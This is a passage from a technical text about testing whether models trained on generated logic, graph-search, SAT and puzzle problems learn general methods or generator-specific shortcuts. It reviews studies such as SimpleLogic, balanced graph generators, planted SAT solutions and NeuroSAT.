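*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) comes closer to a test on a held-out generator. It trained agents for two-player games on generated levels and tested them on human-designed LaserTag arenas and Formula 1 tracks, where they also competed against specialists trained directly on each arena or track. The specialists provide a reference like the one in a transfer gap. But a specialist may have memorised its track, so losing to one doesn't prove that an agent learned a shortcut.

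Jestel and colleagues recently tested their robots, described earlier, on several generators for the same task. An evaluator could run a similar experiment on ProcGen's Maze game by replacing Kruskal's algorithm with depth-first search, keeping the same range of sizes and the random position of the cheese, and training a second agent on the new mazes as a reference. The maze tests by Langosco and colleagues changed the goal's position or appearance but kept Kruskal's algorithm, so they don't show whether the agents also depend on the shape of the corridors it produces.

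## Logic and graph-search problems

Finding a proof resembles searching a graph. The search starts from the given facts, and each rule leads to another statement, though some rules lead nowhere useful. Several generators produce such problems in the same text format, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain why a model trained on one generator scores lower on another. In 2022, a language model trained on problems from one of these generators failed badly on problems from another. In 2024, a different group wrote a generator of graph problems, and a small transformer trained on them solved problems from two other generators almost perfectly.

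### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) defined a small class of logic problems called SimpleLogic in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem involves 5 to 30 statements of the form "Alice is happy", with adjectives from a fixed list of 150. It gives some of the statements as facts and lists up to four times as many rules as statements. Each rule has one to three premises and a conclusion. The model must say whether a further statement, the query, follows.

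In one example, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. The several dozen rules include "If lonely, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull", so the answer is yes. This proof has a *reasoning depth* of three, and SimpleLogic problems go up to six. For a query that doesn't follow, the depth is how far a search must go before every attempted proof fails.

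A simple procedure called *forward chaining* solves all these problems. It marks the facts as true, then repeatedly marks the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all true, until nothing changes.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, an early transformer language model, can represent this procedure by choosing weights by hand that carry it out. The first layer gives each rule three slots for premises and fills any spare ones with a dummy statement that is always true. The next layer checks whether a fact or rule has already established each premise, and produces a number between 0.8 and 1 if the premise is true and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't. The three numbers add up to at least 2.4 when all the premises are true and at most 2.2 otherwise, and the layer marks the conclusion as true only when the sum is at least 2.4.

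In the hand-built BERT, each layer performs one step of forward chaining, and a model with $n$ layers can handle $n-2$ steps. The 12-layer version solved every problem up to depth ten. A trained BERT that fails at depth six therefore has the capacity to solve those problems, although the proof doesn't show that training can find the right weights.

### Two samplers for the same problems

Choosing uniformly among all SimpleLogic problems would make a poor dataset, because more than 99.99 per cent of them have 30 statements and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other samplers:

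- *Rule-priority* sampling chooses the numbers of statements, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and finds the answer by forward chaining.
- *Label-priority* sampling first decides which statements are true and arranges them all in layers. The true statements in the first layer become the facts. Every statement in a later layer gets a rule whose premises come from the layer before and have the same truth value, which guarantees a proof of each true statement. The sampler then adds random rules, rejecting any that would prove a false statement.

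According to Zhang and colleagues, both samplers can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but the label-priority algorithm they print can't produce quite all of them. Suppose A is a fact, and the only rules leading to B and C are "if A, then B" and "if A and B, then C". The premises of the last rule belong to different layers, so the printed algorithm can't generate this problem, though rule-priority sampling can. Any label-priority problem could therefore appear in a rule-priority training set, but the reverse isn't true.

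### Near-perfect scores that don't transfer

Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 problems at each depth with each sampler and trained one BERT on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
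| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

On label-priority problems of depth six, the rule-priority model scores 57.3 per cent and the label-priority model 99.0 per cent, a transfer gap of 41.7 points. On rule-priority problems of depth two, the label-priority model scores 53.0 per cent, which is little better than chance and 46.7 points below the rule-priority model.

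Both models in each comparison answer problems of the same kind and depth, so harder problems can't explain these gaps. The label-priority model also does better on rule-priority problems of depth six than on those of depth two. A sound method that made occasional errors would do worse on the deeper problems.

Training on both samplers didn't produce a general method either. The model scored 95.6 per cent or better at every depth on the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-priority sampler so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and the score at depth six fell to 55.2 per cent, where forward chaining would have scored 100 per cent. They don't report a model trained on the changed sampler, so the transfer gap is unknown.

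### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a logic problem can make more statements provable but never fewer, because every existing proof still works. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*, and it makes the number of rules a clue to whether a given statement is provable.

Suppose a problem has three statements, A, B and C, where A is a fact and C is the query. If each rule has one premise, there are six possible rules: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. C follows if the problem includes A→C, or both A→B and B→C. If a generator picks rules at random, the chance that C follows depends on how many it picks.

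| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that C follows | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, always answering "yes" is right 68 per cent of the time. A solver that counts the rules without reading them, and answers "yes" only when there are at least three, is right 82.5 per cent of the time.

In larger problems too, the chance that the query follows never falls as the number of randomly chosen rules rises, if the statements and facts stay the same. This is because picking $k+1$ different rules at random is equivalent to picking $k$ and then adding one more, and the extra rule can't remove a proof.

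In the rule-priority data, the query followed from the facts and rules in 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. It was also more likely to follow when there were more facts, and less likely when the rules were long, because a rule with three premises is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

Logic determines the direction of this regularity and the generator determines its strength, so it isn't an arbitrary design choice like always placing a coin on the right. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules also predicts the answer under label-priority and uniform sampling, but the exact relationship differs. A model that has learned how many rules usually make a rule-priority query provable would therefore misjudge label-priority problems.

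### Balancing the number of rules

To test whether BERT used this clue, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rule-priority data in which the query followed in half of the problems with each number of rules. Balancing the existing data by discarding problems would have left only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, but nearly all of those with 38. To keep the original mix of sizes, they generated many more problems and discarded most of them.

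The cost is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature have the more common answer, the less common answer makes up only $1-p$ of them and must fill half the places. The sampler therefore has to produce

$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems as it keeps. Zhang and colleagues balanced the data only up to 80 rules, which covers 90 per cent of the problems. This took ten times the usual number, or 5.6 million. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times.

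The table gives the results at depth six.

| Trained on | Rule-priority | Balanced rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The original model's score drops by 7.2 points on problems where the number of rules is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the model's use of this clue, but the model trained on balanced data also drops, by 2.6 points, so the balanced problems are probably a little harder. The transfer gap of 6.1 points is a better estimate of the clue's effect. Counting rules was clearly not the original model's main method, because it still scored 88.3 per cent on problems where counting them is no better than guessing.

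Balancing also raised the score on label-priority problems by 10.8 points. This closes about a quarter of the gap to the model trained on them, so the rest of the gap must have other causes. The conference version, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023), reports that T5, another language model, also failed on problems from the other sampler and generalised better after balancing.

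### How far the argument against removing every clue goes

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all such clues together is infeasible, because a combination of clues predicts the answer better than any one alone. They illustrate this with a single group of rule-priority problems, adding one condition at a time. The average length is the mean number of statements per fact or rule, including the conclusion.

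| Problems with | Query follows | Problems to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The calculation shows that filtering a generator's output becomes wasteful as the number of balanced features grows, but it doesn't cover other ways of making balanced problems. Vompa and Tammet, as described earlier, avoided most of this waste by altering existing problems to reverse their answers while barely changing the counts, though some clues remain.

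Removing *every* predictive feature is also impossible for a simpler reason. The facts, rules and query together determine the answer, so a detailed enough description of a problem always predicts its answer, and no problem that fits the description has the opposite answer to balance it. A model that reasons correctly relies on this same information. A designer only needs to remove the clues that are easier to learn than forward chaining, and the argument doesn't establish how many of those there are.

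### Lookahead in directed graphs

If every rule has a single premise, a logic problem becomes a graph, with a vertex for each statement and an arrow for each rule. Proving the query then means finding a path to it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on acyclic graphs of this kind. The model receives a shuffled list of arrows, a start vertex and a goal vertex reachable from it, and must predict the next vertex on a path to the goal.

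The length of the path is a poor measure of how much searching this takes. If the start has only one exit, the next step is obvious however far away the goal is. Saparov and colleagues instead measure *lookahead*, the number of steps that a search must cover before it can identify the right exit. If $P$ is the path to the goal and $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the paths from the start that otherwise share no vertices with it, the lookahead is

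$$L=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

A search can stop when it reaches the goal or when it has exhausted all the wrong branches, whichever happens first. For example:

```
S → A → B → G
S → C
```

The goal G is three steps from S, but the lookahead is 1 because the branch to C ends there. If C led to D and then E, the lookahead would be 3.

Random graphs rarely require much lookahead. The *naive* generator in these experiments places up to 41 vertices in order and gives each new one between one and four parents, chosen at random from the earlier vertices. Even with one parent each, the 41st vertex would on average be only about 4.3 steps from the first, and additional parents create shorter routes. A large lookahead also requires a long wrong branch from the same start. Values above 6 therefore almost never occur, and most problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, so a model that looks two steps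 ahead and then guesses would score well.

### Training on naive, star and balanced graphs

The *star* generator makes long lookaheads common by putting the start at the centre of several equally long arms and the goal at the end of one of them. However, every vertex except the start has exactly one parent, so a model can trace the arrows back from the goal without having to choose between paths.

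The *balanced* generator sets the lookahead directly and makes every value equally common. It builds a path of $L$ steps to the goal and adds wrong branches that are at least as long. It then adds a path leading into the start, so that the start isn't always the only vertex without a parent. It also adds other vertices with varying numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, and labels all vertices randomly to hide the order of construction.

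Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples from each generator and tested all three on new graphs of every kind:

- The naive-trained model had low accuracy at large lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that did occur in its training data.
- The star-trained model did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones.
- The balanced-trained model was nearly perfect on all three.

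The model trained on the naive generator's problems may have failed because it learned a specific shortcut, or because it had too little practice with long searches. In either case, testing it on problems from held-out seeds of the same generator would not reveal the weakness, because too few of those problems require long searches.

The model trained on balanced graphs passed a test on naive and star graphs, whose generators were held out of its training. However, a model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no larger ones.

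Star graphs have also exposed a shortcut that comes from the training method. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes this shortcut in models that must write the whole path and are shown the correct vertices so far during training. Only the first step requires a search. After that, the model can find each next vertex by looking up a single arrow, and nearly all the training rewards this lookup. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), such models end up choosing the first step at random, which is right only one time in five if the star has five arms. Saparov and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for one vertex at a time and grading only that.

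### What the network computes

A network could score near-perfectly on three generators by using a shortcut that works on all of them. Saparov and colleagues therefore examined the network's internal calculations. They changed parts of the input and individual attention weights, which control how much information passes between parts of the input. They recorded which changes affected the answer and used the results to reconstruct how information moved through the layers.

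The reconstruction suggests that the network stores, for each vertex, a set of vertices it has found to be reachable from that vertex. At every layer, it merges overlapping sets. If the set for 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, the network can add 5 to the set for 1. A set can double in size at each layer, so after five layers it can contain 32 vertices, more than a path of 20 steps does. This method, called *path-merging*, is valid for any graph small enough for the network's number of layers.

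The researchers checked 2,000 new graphs and found path-merging in nearly all the examples for models that had learned the task, but not for an untrained network. The analysis also helps explain the limit at a lookahead of 14. The network often merged smaller sets than it could have, since its training didn't require it to search further.

This is stronger evidence of a general method than the scores alone, but it isn't conclusive. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other rules alongside path-merging on some graphs. Their analysis is also limited to small networks because it requires running the model many times for every input. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) supports the possibility of such a method with a construction in which each added layer doubles how far ahead the transformer can search.

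### Why removing shortcuts worked better on graphs

The main reason balancing helped so much more here than in SimpleLogic may be the form of the question. In SimpleLogic, the model must decide whether a query follows, and the total number of rules affects that answer. In the graph problem, a solution always exists and the model must choose the neighbour that leads to it. The total number of arrows does not help with that choice.

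Saparov and colleagues also built their graphs to block several shortcuts at once, while Zhang and colleagues filtered out one clue. Saparov's group used about 1,600 times as many training examples, and their problems follow a single chain of arrows, whereas a SimpleLogic rule with three premises requires a separate proof of each. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful start would be to ask models for the next step in SimpleLogic problems. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) created the data for this by adding the forward-chaining steps to 840,000 SimpleLogic problems.

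Even with the balanced generator, networks learned the task less reliably on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks with 14 runs for each graph size, and the share of runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the size increased. Making the networks larger did not clearly help. When the networks wrote out a depth-first search, they needed fewer layers, but they still performed poorly as the graphs grew.

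The networks did badly even on their own training distribution, so a shortcut can't explain these failures. Testing on held-out seeds is enough to detect this kind of weakness.

### Random graphs and the number of links

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, mentioned earlier for its transformers' failures on graphs made of two fully linked groups, explains how problems that are too hard can encourage a shortcut. The transformers must predict which pairs of vertices are connected. In the simplified network that the paper analyses, each layer triples the distance over which the network can detect a connection, so $L$ layers can detect connections up to $3^L$ steps long, or nine steps for two layers.

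Some of the random training graphs contain connected vertices that are too far apart for the network to find the route between them, but training still pushes it to answer "connected". It can do so by counting each vertex's links, since vertices with many links are usually connected to each other in random graphs. This shortcut fails on a graph made of two fully linked groups of ten, where every vertex has nine links but 100 of the 190 pairs are unconnected.

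Leaving out the training graphs with distances above nine, the model's limit, fixed much of the problem. A standard two-layer transformer trained on the remaining graphs could handle both the two linked groups and two separate chains, on which it had previously scored almost zero. Keeping a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but leaving out too many graphs did, because a model trained without distances near its limit didn't learn to handle them.

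This explanation doesn't directly account for BERT's failure on SimpleLogic, where no problem needed more than six steps and the hand-built network could perform ten. Training might still find a method that handles fewer steps than the hand-built network does.

### Searches learned by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model where a generator tends to put the goal. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents that search a tree and get a higher reward for reaching the goal sooner. Every depth-first search that always succeeds is equally good if the goal is equally likely to be on any branch, but if some branches are more likely than others, the best strategy tries them from most to least likely.

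An agent that learned this order would still find the goal if another generator favoured different branches, because it backtracks when a branch fails, but it would take more steps. An evaluator who recorded only success would miss this effect, so the number of steps is worth recording too.

Other studies mostly vary the length or size of the problems instead of the generator. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers trained on chain problems that needed at most four steps solved every test problem, including those that needed 11. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) used the same random-graph generators for its training graphs and its larger test graphs. Language models that read graphs as text found worse routes as the graphs grew, even after training on a large set of graphs. Neither result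 shows how the models would perform on a different kind of graph.

### Reasoning models on longer searches

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, compared two generators using large language models from early 2025. On the hard part of NLGraph, a benchmark of random graphs, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path in 99 per cent of problems and DeepSeek's R1 in 96 per cent. But these problems require very little search. In a random graph with $N$ vertices and a probability $p$ of linking any two, the average path length is about

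$$\frac{\ln N-0.577}{\ln(pN)}+\frac12.$$

The smallest and sparsest graphs in this set have $N=26$ and $p=0.3$, which gives 1.8 steps, and the lookahead can't exceed the path length.

Rameshkumar and colleagues then adapted the balanced generator to make graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Accuracy fell sharply as lookahead increased and eventually reached zero. In the reasoning models, the sharp drop mostly came at lookaheads between 100 and 200. OpenAI's larger o3 model, tested at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10 per cent when the starting node had two exits and zero when it had more.

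They conclude that the models don't generalise beyond the complexity typical of their training data. The results don't establish this, because the graphs also became much larger. A graph with a lookahead of 300 and eight branches has at least 2,400 arrows. Even a model with a sound method would follow a 300-step path without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time if it overlooked one arrow in every hundred.

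R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. In 15 of the 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a necessary arrow, and its later steps on the wrong branch were consistent. The models also failed on long chains with no wrong branches, which require no search, but did almost perfectly when the arrows were listed in order. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right arrow in a long shuffled list. A better test of search would fix the number of arrows and the length of the correct path, and vary only the length of the wrong branches.

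The same graphs were harder still when written as if-then sentences, although the models only had to name the next step. Accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent with two branches and about 25 per cent with four, the same as guessing. An evaluator should therefore report the number of branches alongside the score. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* that more recent reasoning models also show weaknesses specific to particular generators on satisfiability problems of equal size.

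How much a benchmark's short lookahead matters depends on the intended use. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in real data and found that a value of 100 was at the 99th percentile in a large knowledge graph derived from Wikidata. Random graphs may be an adequate test for a model that will answer ordinary queries about such a graph, but they are a poor test for one that will check mathematical proofs, since about half of the proofs in the collection the researchers examined had at least 16 lines.

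## Puzzles built around a known answer

The balanced graph generator and label-priority sampling for SimpleLogic both fix the answer before building the rest of the problem. Computer scientists call this *planting* a solution. It guarantees that a solution exists, and the program doesn't have to search for one. However, the planted solution affects how the program chooses the rest of the puzzle, and a model can sometimes infer the answer from those choices without solving the puzzle.

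### A majority vote in 3-SAT

Researchers have studied planting most closely in satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of *clauses*, such as "A or not B or C". Each part of a clause is a *literal*, which is a variable or its negation. A solution must make at least one literal in every clause true. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals.

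Nearly every large random formula with more than about 4.27 clauses per variable is unsatisfiable, so random clauses alone are a poor source of solvable problems. The simplest way to plant a solution is to pick a random value for each variable, draw random clauses, and discard any clause that those values violate.

Discarding clauses biases the remaining ones toward the planted solution. Under that solution, the three literals in a clause can be true or false in eight ways, and the generator rejects only the one in which all three are false. Of the other seven, one has three true literals, three have two, and three have one. That makes 12 true literals out of 21, so 4/7 of the literals agree with the planted solution.

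A solver can exploit this by setting each variable to whichever value its literals favour. Near the density of 4.27, a variable appears about 13 times on average, and the vote is right if at least seven of the 13 literals agree with the planted value:

$$\sum_{i=7}^{13}\binom{13}{i}\left(\tfrac47\right)^i\left(\tfrac37\right)^{13-i}\approx 0.70.$$

Getting 70 per cent of the variables right doesn't solve the formula, but it gives a good starting point for a search that changes one variable at a time. The vote becomes more accurate as clauses are added. It is right about 87 per cent of the time when each variable appears 60 times, and more than 99 per cent when each appears 300 times. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that a majority vote solves such formulas in linear time.

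A neural network trained on these formulas could learn to count literals too, and it would do equally well on held-out seeds.

### Hiding the solution better

Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues (2002), in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*, removed the bias by changing how often the generator uses each kind of clause. Clauses with only one true literal, if used often enough, cancel the surplus of true literals from clauses with two or three, so that exactly half of all literals agree with the planted solution.

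Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005) used a simpler method in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*. Their generator plants a solution and its opposite, so it rejects any clause whose literals are all true or all false under the planted solution. The two solutions bias each variable in opposite directions. zChaff, a leading solver at the time, made 100 to 100,000 times as many decisions on formulas with two planted solutions as on formulas with one.

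Comparing pairs of literals reveals a pattern in these formulas that counting literals does not. Two literals from the same clause have the same truth value in only a third of cases, compared with half by chance. Guessing one variable therefore gives a hint about every variable that shares a clause with it. This probably explains why WalkSAT, a program that repeatedly changes one variable, can still solve these formulas fairly quickly. In the experiments by Barthel and colleagues, its running time grew as the number of variables to the power 2.3, compared with 1.58 for plain planting. At those rates, ten times as many variables would take about 200 times as long, compared with 38 times for plain planting.

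In one of the balanced settings, the frequencies of single literals and pairs don't reveal the solution, but it is still easy to find. A quarter of the clauses have three true literals and the rest have one, so every clause has an odd number of true literals. A solver designed to use this fact can replace each clause with a parity equation and solve all the equations together by Gaussian elimination. WalkSAT, which doesn't use the equations, takes exponential time on the same formulas.

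| Generator | Clauses with 3, 2 and 1 true literals (%) | Literals that agree with the solution (%) | Growth of WalkSAT's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planting | 14, 43, 43 | 57 | Polynomial |
| A solution and its opposite | 0, 50, 50 | 50 | Polynomial |
| Balanced, one hard setting | 20, 10, 70 | 50 | Exponential |
| Balanced, always an odd number | 25, 0, 75 | 50 | Exponential, but elimination is fast |
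| Deceptive | 5, 32, 63 | 47 | Exponential |

The deceptive formulas in the last row come from *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005). The generator gives a clause with $t$ true literals a weight of $q^t$, and the row uses $q=0.5$. Fewer than half the literals then agree with the solution, which leads WalkSAT away from it. This works against a solver with fixed rules, but a trained model could learn to give each variable the sign it appears with less often, which would be right for about 58 per cent of variables that appear 13 times. A balanced generator is therefore safer for testing trained models.

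It isn't entirely clear which balanced settings are hard. Barthel and colleagues expected formulas to be easy when fewer than about 7.7 per cent of their clauses have three true literals. The figure for the balanced version of the $q^t$ generator is 7.3 per cent, but Jia and colleagues found that WalkSAT's running time on its formulas grew exponentially.

Researchers now call a planted solution *quiet* if the formula is hard to distinguish from a random one. The generator in *Quiet Planting* can plant many solutions, with any chosen pattern of differences between them, while making any small enough group of literals in a clause look random. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this defeats algorithms that use only averages over the clauses. Elimination still works, as it does on the odd-number formulas, unless the generator adds a little noise. The solution is easier to hide in some other problems.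 *Hiding solutions in model RB* (2021) proves that planting one or two solutions in one family of constraint problems leaves the distribution of large instances essentially unchanged.

### NeuroSAT and formulas that differ in one literal

When the task is to decide whether a solution exists, the generator also has to make unsatisfiable formulas that look like the satisfiable ones. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) does this by generating formulas in pairs. The program adds random clauses one at a time until a conventional solver finds that the formula is unsatisfiable. It then reverses one literal in the last clause to produce the satisfiable formula in the pair.

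Reversing one literal in the last clause always makes the formula satisfiable again. Before that clause was added, the formula had at least one solution, and each of those solutions must make every literal in the clause false. Reversing any one of these literals therefore makes the clause true. The two formulas have the same number of variables and clauses and the same clause lengths, and differ in one literal out of about a thousand. A shortcut baseline that used only those counts and lengths would score exactly 50 per cent.

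The network, NeuroSAT, represents a formula as a graph of literals and clauses that repeatedly exchange information. It learned only from the labels "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. On new formulas with 40 variables, it was right 85 per cent of the time. Selsam and colleagues could also read a solution from the network's internal values for 70 per cent of the satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT usually answered "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it found a solution, then switched to "satisfiable".

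They then tested it on held-out generators, using 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded problems on small graphs, such as colouring the vertices, and recovered solutions for 85 per cent of them. A solution is stronger evidence than a correct "yes" because anyone can check that it satisfies every clause.

A second experiment shows that pairing isn't enough. Selsam and colleagues trained the same kind of network on pairs of formulas that again differed in one literal, but every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. This network, NeuroUNSAT, scored 100 per cent on held-out seeds, apparently by recognising the three contradictions. The researchers didn't expect it to recognise others. NeuroUNSAT would have looked like the better reasoner on test scores alone.

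### Scores on seven SAT generators

In *G4SATBench* (2023), Li, Guo and Si retrained NeuroSAT and several similar networks on formulas from seven generators. The table shows how accurately NeuroSAT decided whether new formulas from the generator it was trained on were satisfiable. For the first four generators, easy formulas have 10 to 40 variables and medium ones have 40 to 200.

| Generator | Problems | Easy (%) | Medium (%) |
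|---|---|---|---|
| SR | Selsam and colleagues' pairs | 96.0 | 78.0 |
| 3-SAT | Random clauses near the critical density | 96.3 | 84.9 |
| CA | Variables in groups, as in industrial problems | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| PS | Some variables appear far more often than others | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| k-Clique | Find k vertices that are all linked | 97.9 | 89.4 |
| k-Domset | Find k vertices that are next to all the others | 99.8 | 99.7 |
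| k-Vercov | Find k vertices that touch every link | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The medium SR pairs were the hardest, which Li and colleagues attribute to the single-literal difference. High scores elsewhere don't necessarily mean the network could find solutions. A version of NeuroSAT trained to find them did so for 70.8 per cent of the satisfiable medium CA formulas, while the yes/no version was right 99.6 per cent of the time. Some of the yes/no version's accuracy may come from features that are easier to detect than a solution.

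Li and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT and one other network on every generator. The networks usually predicted satisfiability poorly on generators they hadn't trained on, but those trained on SR transferred better. SR's pairs may have blocked shortcuts, but its problems were also the hardest, and the comparison can't separate the two possible causes. Each result also came from a single training seed.

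When the task was to find a solution, networks trained on any of the first four generators transferred well to other easy problems. Those trained on the three kinds of graph problem did not, and Li and colleagues suspect these networks learned features specific to those graphs. In a third task, predicting which variables take part in a contradiction, networks transferred well except with CA. Most variables take part in the other datasets, but most CA variables do not, so a network that had learned the usual proportion would do badly on CA.

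These networks were experiments in what a neural network can learn and were never serious competition for conventional solvers. The conventional solver CaDiCaL found solutions to all the satisfiable easy and medium formulas, in less than a twentieth of a second on average.

### What an efficient generator has to leave out

A more careful generator can remove particular artifacts, but its output can be only so representative, even in theory. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that, if a standard assumption holds, an efficient generator of labelled yes/no problems can't produce every instance of an NP-hard problem.

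An efficient program here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an efficient program can check. For SAT, the proof is a solution. *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. NP-hard problems, including SAT, are at least as hard as everything in NP. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. If they are, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable.

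Suppose an efficient generator prints a formula with the correct label "unsatisfiable". Anyone who knows the random numbers it used can rerun it and get the same formula and label, so those numbers are a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If the generator could print every unsatisfiable formula, all of them would have short proofs, which contradicts the assumption that NP ≠ coNP.

The same argument applies to the "yes" instances, so every instance the generator makes has a short proof of its label. Classifying those instances is therefore in both NP and coNP, and under the assumption no such problem is NP-hard. A model could classify the generator's output perfectly without being able to solve the original problem.

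Mixing generators doesn't remove this limit. A program that picks one of ten efficient generators at random is itself an efficient generator, so the theorem applies to it too. Testing on a held-out generator can still expose a shortcut, but no collection of efficient generators that produce correct labels can cover all of an NP-hard problem.

The theorem has several limits:

- It concerns growth as problems get larger, so it doesn't apply to a fixed size such as a 9×9 Sudoku.
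- It requires the generator to supply labels efficiently. The program that made NeuroSAT's pairs called a solver that can take exponential time, which was practical only because the formulas were small.
- In SAT, the missing instances are unsatisfiable formulas. Plain planting can produce every satisfiable one, although some are extremely unlikely.
- It doesn't say how many instances are missing, or that the remaining problem is easy. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an NP-hard problem for which the first bit reveals the label of nearly every large instance that any efficient generator can make, but they designed it to be an extreme case.

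In one experiment on a realistic problem, a neural network was trained to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small, balanced set of query pairs, and a program then made 99 altered copies of each pair, using changes that preserve the label. After training on 15 million examples, the network scored 94.2 per cent on new pairs made in the same way. It did much worse on a complete set of 537 million short pairs, even though answering "no" every time would have scored over 90 per cent. It did worse still on a balanced set of long pairs labelled directly by the prover.

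Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the network learned to exploit the way the program made its examples, and the list of changes suggests how. For a "yes" pair, the program could add conditions to the narrower query or remove them from the broader one. For a "no" pair, it could only add conditions to the supposedly broader query. After dozens of changes, the relative length of the two queries would have been a strong clue to the label. No network trained on prover-labelled pairs was available for comparison, so some of the drop on the long pairs could also be due to their difficulty.

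### Sudoku clues

Many Sudoku generators remove numbers from a completed grid to make a *minimal* puzzle, which has one solution but would have several if it lost any clue. The standard method removes clues one at a time, putting back any needed to keep the solution unique, until it can't remove any more.

Every grid yields a puzzle this way, but not all minimal puzzles are equally likely. Berthier suspected in *Unbiased Statistics of a CSP* (2011) that the method favours puzzles with fewer clues, and he confirmed it in his book *Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles* (2013). This is probably because a clue stays only if it has become necessary by the time the program tries to remove it, and a puzzle with more clues needs this to happen more times.

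Berthier also gives an unbiased method, which deletes each of the 81 numbers with probability 1/2, keeps the result if it is minimal, and otherwise starts again with a new grid. Every selection of cells is equally likely, so every minimal puzzle is too, but the program discards almost everything it makes.

His controlled-bias generator is a compromise. It removes clues one at a time, but starts again with a new grid as soon as a removal allows a second solution. For a given grid, it makes a particular minimal puzzle with $k$ clues only if the first $81-k$ cells it picks are exactly the right ones, which has probability

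$$\frac{1}{\binom{81}{k}}.$$

A particular 24-clue puzzle is therefore 4.9 times as likely as a particular 26-clue one. Because the size of this bias is known, an evaluator can correct for it by giving each 26-clue puzzle 4.9 times the weight of a 24-clue one. The correction matters even if the solver never counts the clues, because a bias in their number may also affect other properties, including difficulty.

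### Knights and knaves with one changed statement

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), Xie and colleagues changed such puzzles by replacing either a person's whole statement or only its smallest part, such as "Jacob is a knight".

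In one of the changed puzzles, Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is. Whether Jacob is a knight or a knave, he can say this only if Oliver is a knight. Oliver says that they are both knights, so Jacob must be one too. If Oliver had instead said that he was a knight and Jacob was a knave, Jacob would be a knave. A model that had memorised one version would probably give the wrong answer to the other.

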